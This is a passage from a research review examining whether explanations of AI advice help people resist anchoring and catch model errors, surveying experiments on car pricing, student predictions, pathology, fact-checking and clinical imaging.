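| Traffic light and SHAP plot | 2,806 | 5,122 | 5,439 |
| Model's price | 1,121 | 2,084 | 4,173 |

On the unfairly priced cars, where staying near the asking price is a mistake, people with the traffic light ended up only about €459 further from the asking price than people with no support, and people with both aids only about €114 further. Haag and colleagues did not test these differences, but their standard errors imply margins of roughly ±€1,600 to €1,700, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

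They tested the interaction term instead, which is the difference between the light's effects on fairly and unfairly priced cars. The light brought estimates €1,917 closer to the asking price on fairly priced cars and moved them €459 further from it on unfairly priced ones. This gives an interaction of €2,376, which is statistically significant. It shows that people responded differently to green and red lights, but not that a red light moved anyone further from an unfair price than they would have been without help. About four-fifths of the interaction comes from the fairly priced cars, where people moved towards the anchor.

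That response was sensible, because without support people stayed about as far from fair prices as from unfair ones, and the green light helped them see which prices deserved more weight. But this is better described as making good use of a reliable figure than as resisting a misleading one.

It is also doubtful that participants' estimates were too close to the asking prices in the first place. In the first experiment, their estimates averaged about €11,300, while the asking prices averaged €16,427 and the model's prices €13,967. Even for unfairly priced cars, the estimates of people without support were on average further below the asking price than the model's. These are averages, so some individuals may still have stayed too close.

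Haag and colleagues infer that asking prices acted as anchors because estimates averaged €10,925 with them and €9,419 without. But both averages are below the model's, so the asking prices moved people in the right direction, towards the model's average. The comparison is also not randomised, because the researchers recruited participants for the two experiments through different online panels.

When people could see the asking price, the average error fell by €325 with the light, €345 with the plot and €475 with both, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. When there was no asking price, SHAP plots reduced the average error by €664. This just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059), but it suggests that the plots may help people who have little other information.

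The irrelevant garage advertisement was a cleaner test. It had no detectable effect in the first experiment, where estimates averaged €11,256 with it and €11,384 without it. Participants in that experiment could also see the asking price, and may have relied on that relevant figure instead. The advertisement did raise estimates in the second experiment, so that experiment could test whether the plots reduced its effect.

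Testing whether SHAP plots weakened anchoring requires comparing how much the advertisement raised estimates with and without a plot. Haag and colleagues instead report a comparison of only the estimates made with the advertisement, which found no significant difference between people with and without plots (*p* = 0.851). This comparison could miss a real reduction in anchoring if the plots also changed estimates made without the advertisement. The result therefore gives no evidence that the plots helped, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

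Wang and colleagues had in mind explanations that accompany an AI's output, so the fairest test of their proposal compares the traffic light alone with the light and plot together. On unfairly priced cars, people with both ended up about €346 closer to the asking price than people with the light alone, a difference well within the margin of error. This result doesn't support Haag and colleagues' suggestion that the plot strengthened the light's effect. A better explanation might do more. Haag and colleagues used standard SHAP plots, which people can find hard to interpret, and suggest showing each feature's contribution in euros.

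### The AI's answer as the anchor

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat anchoring on AI advice as giving the advice too much weight. In their model, a person combines the evidence in the case, the AI's answer and a prior expectation. If the question is whether a student will pass or fail a class, then

odds of a pass = *D*ˣ × *A*ʸ × *P*ᶻ

where *P* is the odds before seeing anything, *D* is how strongly the student's record favours a pass over a fail, and *A* is how strongly the AI's answer does. The exponents show how much weight the person gives to each. A perfectly rational person has exponents of 1, and someone who anchors on the AI has a *y* above 1.

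Suppose a person starts out thinking that a student is equally likely to pass or fail, so *P* = 1. The AI predicts a pass, and the person believes the AI is right 85% of the time, so *A* = 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. The student's record favours a fail by 8 to 1, so *D* = 1/8. With all exponents at 1, the odds of a pass are 5.7 ÷ 8, or about 0.7, and the person rejects the AI's prediction. If *y* is 1.5 instead, the odds rise to about 1.7, and the person accepts it.

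Nobody can observe *y* directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring by how often people agree with the AI. A higher *y* makes agreement more likely.

#### More time to decide

Rastogi and colleagues first tested whether extra time weakens anchoring, as the insufficient-adjustment account suggests. They asked 47 people recruited online to predict whether each student would pass, based on ten facts such as absences, past failures and parents' education. Participants first practised on 15 cases with feedback. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this rate.

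In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to create an error that participants could plausibly catch. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case, in blocks of nine, and could not move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

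This is some evidence that more time weakens anchoring, but it isn't strong. Each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. The estimated increase was one percentage point per second, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The analysis also did not separate right from wrong advice among the other 28 cases, so the experiment can't show whether longer deliberation led people to reject more good advice.

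#### Telling people when the AI is unsure

Giving people more time on every case would slow the work, and they don't need to move away from correct advice. Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving them more time on the cases where the AI is least confident. They proved that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if extra time improves decisions when the AI is unsure and makes them worse when it is confident.

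They tested the idea in a second experiment with 479 people and 40 cases. Participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked, such as how long the student studied each week, so they had a real chance of correcting it. The AI was about 60% accurate, though the researchers again described it as 85% accurate. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Another group had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, which the researchers call an explanation.

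The second column below gives accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. For the groups that saw AI advice, this accuracy is the error recovery rate.

| Group | AI wrong and unsure | All cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, about 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, 25 seconds when unsure and 10 when confident | 37.5% | 61.0% |
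| Same schedule, with confidence label | 43.8% | 61.9% |

People with the label recovered from more of these errors than the other three AI groups combined (*p* = 0.003). They gained 6.3 percentage points over people on the same schedule without a label, about a quarter of the 24.3 points that people on that schedule had lost by seeing the wrong advice. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in every group.

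Unlike a SHAP plot or a written argument, the label gave people a reason to doubt the advice rather than a reason for the answer, so it isn't an explanation in the usual sense. The result suggests that warning people about unreliable advice can help them move away from it. No group saw the label without the special schedule, so the result doesn't show how well the label would work on its own.

The second experiment also weakens the case for extra time. On wrong, low-confidence predictions, people with 25 seconds and no label did only about one point better than people with 18 seconds. On high-confidence cases, people with 10 seconds agreed with the AI 84% of the time, while the groups that averaged 17.5 seconds agreed about 88% of the time. If having less time had strengthened anchoring, the 10-second group should have agreed more often. Rastogi and colleagues think people on this schedule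 may have come to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its least certain predictions.

#### Is following the advice a bias?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that researchers cannot tell anchoring from sensible deference by measuring agreement with the AI. One person might start from the AI's answer and adjust too little. Another might decide to follow a system described as 85% accurate unless there is a clear reason not to. Both will accept many of the AI's wrong answers, but only the first is anchoring. Participants had also seen the AI reach 85% accuracy in practice, so they had good reason to believe the figure.

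The researchers' own model shows the problem. In the first experiment, the predictions that participants saw in the test were right only 58.3% of the time, which gives an *A* of 1.4. Someone who knew this would need a *y* of about 5.2 to give the advice as much weight as a rational person who believed the 85% figure. Their answers would be identical, even though the first person is severely anchored and the second isn't anchored at all. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know how accurate each person believed the AI was.

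Collins also reads the second experiment's results as a trade-off, in which groups that followed wrong advice less often also followed right advice less often. That would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. Rastogi and colleagues instead describe the four AI groups as similar on everything except wrong, low-confidence predictions. Overall scores were nearly identical, so both the net gain and any loss on right advice were small.

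Collins argues that in most statistical tasks, the greater problem is that people move too far from good advice. For example, in a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants who had chosen to use a forecasting model could change ten of its forecasts, and their changes made the forecasts worse on average. An explanation that led these people to rely less on the model would have made their forecasts even worse.

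The objection is a good reason not to treat every accepted error as anchoring, but the errors still matter. In the second experiment, on cases where the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people were right about 62% of the time without the AI and less than 40% of the time when they saw its answer without a confidence label. An explanation that reduced this drop in accuracy without causing people to reject good advice would be useful, whether or not the errors are anchoring.

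#### Pathologists and tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI advice influenced specialists. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

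With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some experts abandoned correct estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert switched from the right side to the wrong side, matching the AI. In 29 cases, an expert switched from the wrong side to the right side, also matching the AI.

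The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, so the rate among cases where a negative consultation was possible must have been higher. But the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. Tumour cell percentages are hard to judge by eye, and an expert who repeated the task two weeks later without AI would probably also have crossed the threshold sometimes. The experiment did not include a repeat without AI.

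Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The weight on the AI was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. A separate measure of reliance showed a statistically significant rise, from 0.48 to 0.54. However, this measure counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, even a move away from the advice. An expert who moved from 40% to 30% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% would score 0.25.

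A weight near one half isn't excessive in itself. Better evidence of bias comes from a supplementary analysis, in which experts also moved towards AI estimates that were worse than their own, though less strongly. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but these averages come from few cases.

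Every expert who saw an AI estimate also saw the cells the AI had detected, along with prototypes, which are examples meant to explain its reasoning. Because no one saw an estimate alone, the experiment can't show whether explanations strengthened or weakened anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes may have increased trust in the AI and therefore the biases they measured.

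### First impressions of the system

People can also anchor on their early experience of an AI, which psychologists also call a primacy or order effect. If its first answers are good, they may keep trusting it on tasks it does badly, and if they are bad, they may ignore its strengths. An explanation could in principle correct this impression by showing what the system detects well and what it confuses.

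*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a tool for searching cooking videos. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the AI detected reliably, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified. About half of the 110 students in the analysis started with the rules where the AI was reliable, and the rest started with the others.

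About half of the students in each order also saw explanations. When they opened a video, they could see which segments the AI had used, which activities it had labelled there, and its confidence in each action or object. The researchers expected these explanations to reduce or remove the effect of first impressions.

In one experiment, students who met the AI's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, with or without explanations. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes or the effect of order. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that explanations weaken anchoring, though with only 26 to 29 students in each of the four groups, it could have missed a moderate benefit.

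Students who saw the AI's weaknesses first, however, later underestimated how accurately it detected the things it was good at, and they were less confident in those estimates. Nourani and colleagues conclude that good first impressions cause automation bias and bad ones cause people to underrate the system. The claim about automation bias is an inference from the number of mistakes, because the researchers did not report how often students accepted the AI's wrong results.

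The explanations did make students more confident in their predictions of what the AI would do, but not more accurate. After the task, students predicted whether it would match particular images to a search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who had not, and both rates were only slightly better than guessing. The increase in confidence was larger among students who had seen the AI's weaknesses first. Students who had seen explanations had also run fewer searches for each rule. An explanation that increases confidence and reduces checking could make a mistaken first impression harder to correct.

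The tool's design may be partly responsible. If the AI wrongly reported an activity, students could find the error by opening one of a few matching videos. If it missed an activity, the video was usually in a much longer list of non-matches, and the explanation appeared only after a student opened that video. Explanations could therefore do little to help students find the errors that took the most searching.

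*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) also studied first impressions, with 713 people and a task in which nobody could skip the explanation. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the region an AI had used to recognise a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could choose when it made errors.

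In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group and fell from 80% to 40% for another, while for a third it stayed at 60% throughout. All groups saw the same images, so only the order of the errors differed.

Agreement was the share of the AI's box that the participant's final box covered. Even perfect corrections would have produced about 12.5% agreement with wrong boxes, because half of those boxes overlapped the face by 25%. On hard images with wrong boxes, agreement was 19% among people who had met most of the errors early and 24% in the other two groups. On easy images, it was between 13% and 15% in every group. Early errors therefore made people slightly less willing to go along with bad explanations, but only when the face was hard to find.

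The second experiment tested whether an impression of the AI lasts after the system changes. Another 354 people completed two sessions, believing that the researchers had updated the AI in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, and the second session was identical for everyone. Agreement with the AI in the second session was 63%, 62% and 61% respectively, and the earlier experience had no significant effect. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they learn that a model has changed.

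These effects are much weaker than the earlier study would suggest, but differences between the tasks could explain this. Nourani's students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the AI, while Pesenti's participants had to judge every box and could move it. Having to examine each explanation may reduce the influence of a general impression of the system. The experiments can't confirm this, because the boxes were the explanations and no participants worked without them.

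When the order of cases causes the anchoring, changing the order is a more direct remedy than explaining the AI. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) reordered cases for reviewers who were anchored on their own recent decisions, and reduced the bias without explanations.

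## Do explanations written by language models help people catch the model's mistakes?

When a language model gives reasons for a wrong answer, the reasons might expose the mistake, for example by contradicting each other, or make the answer more convincing. An experiment from before chatbots became common, which used arguments written by a person, suggested that reasons can make people accept more wrong answers.

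### Human-written arguments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, and about 100 completed each version. In two, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, each with four possible answers. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

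Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words. The researchers found no automated method that could explain LSAT answers well, so one of them shortened a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. When the AI chose a wrong answer, the explanation was therefore an argument written to support it.

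On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they did no better than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone were right about the reviews the AI misjudged, so its mistakes were probably easier to notice.

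Among participants who said they had used the explanations, about 17% in the review tasks and 2% in the LSAT task described using them to check the AI's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the arguments in the LSAT explanations took more effort to verify.

They also tried showing reasons for the AI's top two answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

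### Visual puzzles

Cohen and colleagues later tested explanations from language models on visual puzzles and LSAT questions. In their staged study of 27 people, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. People who started with written explanations were more accurate early in the session than those who started with heatmaps (43.1% compared with 20.0%), but this comparison was exploratory and the groups were very small.

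The second study had 100 participants in five groups of 20. Each person solved ten puzzles with eight possible answers each. For those who had AI advice, the AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Average accuracy was 24.6% without AI, 53.5% with the AI's answer alone, 55.0% with a heatmap and 57.0% with a written explanation. People who instead saw the probability that the AI gave to each option scored 60.5%, about the same as the AI's own 60%.

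People given written explanations accepted 84.2% of the right advice but recovered from only 16.2% of the errors (13 of 80), the lowest rate for any form of AI support. People given probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right advice and recovered from 37.5% of the errors (30 of 80). Given the overall accuracies, people who saw only the answer must have accepted no more than about 78% of the right advice. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

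The evidence for a difference in error recovery is weaker than it first appeared. The first version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, reported a highly significant difference and concluded that explanations substantially reduced people's ability to recover from errors. But it gave the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake. In the revised version, which has a new title, the difference across conditions falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.055).

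The groups also saw different AI systems. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the probabilities came with answers from DCNet, a neural network that processes the puzzle images directly. The researchers chose each group's ten puzzles separately to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. Some of the difference in error recovery may therefore be due to how easy the mistakes were to notice rather than how the AI's answers were presented.

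DCNet's probabilities contained useful information about its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if DCNet had made the decision whenever its top answer was more than ten percentage points ahead of the next, and the person had made the decision in all other cases. This calculation reuses the answers from the probability group, so it still needs a test with new participants.

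### Logic questions

The third study found a much better result for written explanations. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group saw only the model's answers. A second group also saw its explanations, a third its stated probabilities, and a fourth the human-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

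| | Right advice accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Human-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In the clearest case so far of a language model's explanations helping people both use its correct answers and correct its mistakes, people who saw the explanations did more of each than people who saw only the answers. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they weren't simply following it more often.

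Even so, when the AI was wrong, people with these explanations failed to give the right answer in 42 of 80 cases, compared with 58 of 80 for people who saw only the AI's answer. If all 160 decisions were independent, the margin of error on this 20-percentage-point improvement would be about ±15 points. The true margin may be larger, because each participant made four of these decisions.

The accuracy gain was statistically significant in a direct comparison between the groups. The significance of the gain in error recovery is harder to assess, because the paper again gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy. The participants were all STEM students. Nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the study can't show how the group with explanations would have done without it.

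In the earlier experiment, Bansal and colleagues found that when the AI's advice was wrong, people were less accurate with human-written explanations than with the AI's confidence. Cohen and colleagues' study did not show the same harm. Recovery was 36.2% with those explanations and 35.0% with probabilities. The study had only 20 people in each group, so its result neither contradicts nor supports the earlier one.

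### Why text may have helped with logic but not puzzles

Cohen and colleagues think the difference comes from the format of the tasks, which makes explanations easier to check for LSAT questions than for visual puzzles. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a person has to turn sentences into shapes and positions and compare them with the panels. An LSAT question is already text, so a person can compare the explanation with the passage and the answer choices.

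Another plausible reason is that, for each LSAT question, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a short explanation of every answer choice and how it related to the question. People who doubted ChatGPT-5's answer could therefore read about the alternatives and might find the right one. The puzzle explanations gave reasons for only one choice, so anyone who doubted Claude's answer had to find an alternative without help.

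This may also explain why the LSAT explanations worked better than Bansal and colleagues' results would suggest. Bansal and colleagues wrote arguments to support the wrong answers, but Cohen and colleagues asked the model only to describe each answer. A model that picks the wrong answer could still describe the right one accurately.

The two studies also used different language models, which may have written explanations of different quality. To separate these possibilities, researchers could test both tasks with the same model, giving some people explanations of every option and others an explanation of only the chosen option. These two studies alone don't show that written explanations generally work for verbal tasks and fail for visual ones.

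The probabilities showed the opposite pattern, helping people with the puzzles but not the LSAT questions. DCNet often spread its probabilities across several puzzle answers, which gave some indication of when it might be wrong. ChatGPT-5 usually assigned a very high probability to its chosen LSAT answer, right or wrong, so its probabilities gave people little help in deciding when to doubt it.

### Factual claims

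Experiments on factual questions show that verbal explanations can also mislead. Someone who doesn't know how many moons Neptune has can't verify the model's answer by thinking harder about its explanation.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors had written them to fool readers. There were five groups of 16 people. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, the third saw an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and the fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw a contrastive explanation, with one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false.

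GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the 200 test claims. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where that verdict was right and claims where it was wrong.

| | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

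Explanations helped people more than passages did when the AI was right, but people given a wrong explanation accepted the AI's wrong verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) and passages (73%), though people took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages.

Contrastive explanations raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims the AI had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it had judged correctly. Both differences were statistically significant. People no longer had a single verdict to follow, so they had to decide which of the two opposing arguments was stronger. GPT-3.5 sometimes invented facts to support the wrong side. For example, one argument placed the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, while the opposing argument correctly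 placed him fifth.

Showing people both the passages and an explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy over showing either one alone. People who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they were probably reading the passages, but they still got only 43% of claims right when the explanation was wrong. For about 18% of the claims in the test set, the passages didn't contain all the evidence needed for a correct judgment.

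The experiment never showed people GPT-3.5's verdicts without its reasons, so we can't tell which of the two misled them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the effects of answers and explanations in a larger experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Its responses contained either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, links to sources or both.

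| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Averaged across responses with and without sources, explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers from about 70% to 79%, and of wrong answers from about 73% to 80%. Because the two increases are similar, the explanations mainly made people agree with Theta more often, whether or not it was right. Sources alone made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but adding an explanation removed most of that benefit.

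People accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. In a pilot test, fewer than half of the people answered each question correctly without help, so many participants may have already believed Theta's wrong answers.

### Contradictions and evidence

Both experiments suggest that people sometimes catch a language model's mistake because the model contradicts itself. When people in Si and colleagues' explanation group correctly rejected a wrong verdict, about 41% of the reasons they gave mentioned a contradiction. For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labeled the claim false but then gave an account of his death and burial that confirmed it.

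Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers. One of the three, written by Theta, placed more than two-thirds of South America's population in Brazil but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

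The researchers didn't create these contradictions or assign them at random, so the three questions may also have been easier. But even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, people still accepted more than two-thirds of the answers that came with them. This clue also appears only when the model makes a visible mistake in its reasoning. A better model could make fewer such mistakes and still be wrong about a fact, leaving readers with a consistent explanation of a false answer.

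Sources offer a more dependable check, but only if people read them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, accuracy was 37.0% among people who opened at least one and 24.2% among people who opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Some participants said links made an answer seem more credible, and others were suspicious of answers without them.

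Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. The researchers made the evidence easier to reach by providing two short documents beside each verdict, which participants could open without leaving the page. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents.

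| | Right advice used | Wrong advice used |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Neither kind of explanation had a statistically significant effect on how often people used the AI's advice. The researchers had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. The small differences in the table are in that direction, but the margin of error on each comparison of wrong advice is at least ±8 points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or harm from either kind.

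People used the documents much more than participants in Kim and colleagues' study used links. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and people named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions. Explanations reduced this checking. Without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. But overreliance didn't clearly rise, perhaps because most people with explanations still looked at some of the evidence.

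However, overreliance was low partly because participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed, so they could reject a wrong verdict without working out the truth. Warren and colleagues chose these options after people in early trials had concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI. They also removed the names of the sources and told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, which people outside the experiment would have to judge for themselves.

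*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, reprints this study and so doesn't count as a replication.

### Reasons without new evidence

Explanations can improve accuracy even when they don't help people find errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from GPT-5.1, and half also saw its reasons. Three car experts had decided which prices were reasonable, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them on 75% of the cars.

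Explanations increased acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant difference. This raised average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. There was no sign that explanations made people better at finding the AI's errors. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.1's explanations described the car's condition or specifications, which participants could already see in the listing. They didn't provide sale prices of similar cars or other outside evidence that participants could use to check the model's judgment. Mishra and colleagues think this may be why the explanations made the advice more persuasive without making mistakes easier to detect.

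Half of the participants, some with explanations and some without, also saw two separate assessments from GPT-5.1. One was based only on the photographs and asking price, and the other only on the technical details and asking price. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time both when these assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was correct, but participants received no feedback from which they could learn this.

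When the two assessments agreed, showing them made people more likely to accept right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but less likely to reject wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). It made almost no difference when the assessments disagreed. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model and could share the same mistake.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, also found that agreement between explanations mattered. They used a language model to write two explanations of whether a claim was misinformation, one about its wording and one about its social context, such as who had shared it. People judged claims more accurately when the two explanations agreed. When the explanations conflicted, people did no better than those who saw none. These results are for overall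 accuracy, so they don't show whether agreement also made people accept more of the AI's mistakes.

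## What happened when clinicians were given explanations?

Apart from the pathologists who estimated tumour cells, most participants in the experiments so far had little or no professional training in the task. Clinicians know what disease looks like, so they may be better at noticing when an explanation doesn't fit the case. But wrong advice misleads them too, sometimes badly.

### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

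In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

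These figures compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, without a baseline of no suggestions. Right suggestions probably raised accuracy, and the radiologists would have made some errors on their own, so the harm from wrong advice was probably smaller than the gaps of about 60 and 37 points. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the suggestions also came from a simulated AI.

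In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the drop among inexperienced readers is large.

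### Heatmaps and biased models

In 2023, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested whether radiologists would reject wrong AI suggestions more often if they could see which part of a mammogram had led to each suggestion. The 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, reports that heatmaps did not reduce overreliance, with or without numerical information. Rezazade Mehrizi's team designed the heatmaps by hand, so a poor explanation algorithm can't account for the result.

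In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. They saw some advice from a standard AI model and some from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-rays.

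| | Accuracy (approximate) | Change from no AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64% | −9.1 |

The 9.1-point fall in accuracy is the difference between biased advice with a heatmap and no advice at all, although it is often quoted as a finding about explanations. Biased advice without a heatmap lowered accuracy by more. With biased advice, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with the heatmap than without it (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the heatmaps may have slightly lowered accuracy or undone more than half of the harm. With the standard model, they added about 1.5 points.

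Jin and colleagues found a similarly small effect when 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din and colleagues report that the surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% after they also saw a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant. When the heatmaps led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were incorrect.

These results fit the idea that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. A heatmap can show a radiologist which patch of breast tissue influenced the AI, but the radiologist still has to decide whether that patch looks malignant. A heatmap might also expose a biased model by highlighting something irrelevant to the disease, such as an area outside the lungs, but clinicians would have to recognise this as a sign of a faulty model and then make the diagnosis themselves.

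### Where intensive-care doctors looked

Clinicians can't benefit from an explanation they don't look at. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors as they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. In each scenario, the doctors examined the patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them a fictional AI's recommended doses, some safe and some unsafe, beside four explanations, and they could change their own doses. The explanations included similar training examples and the importance of each feature.

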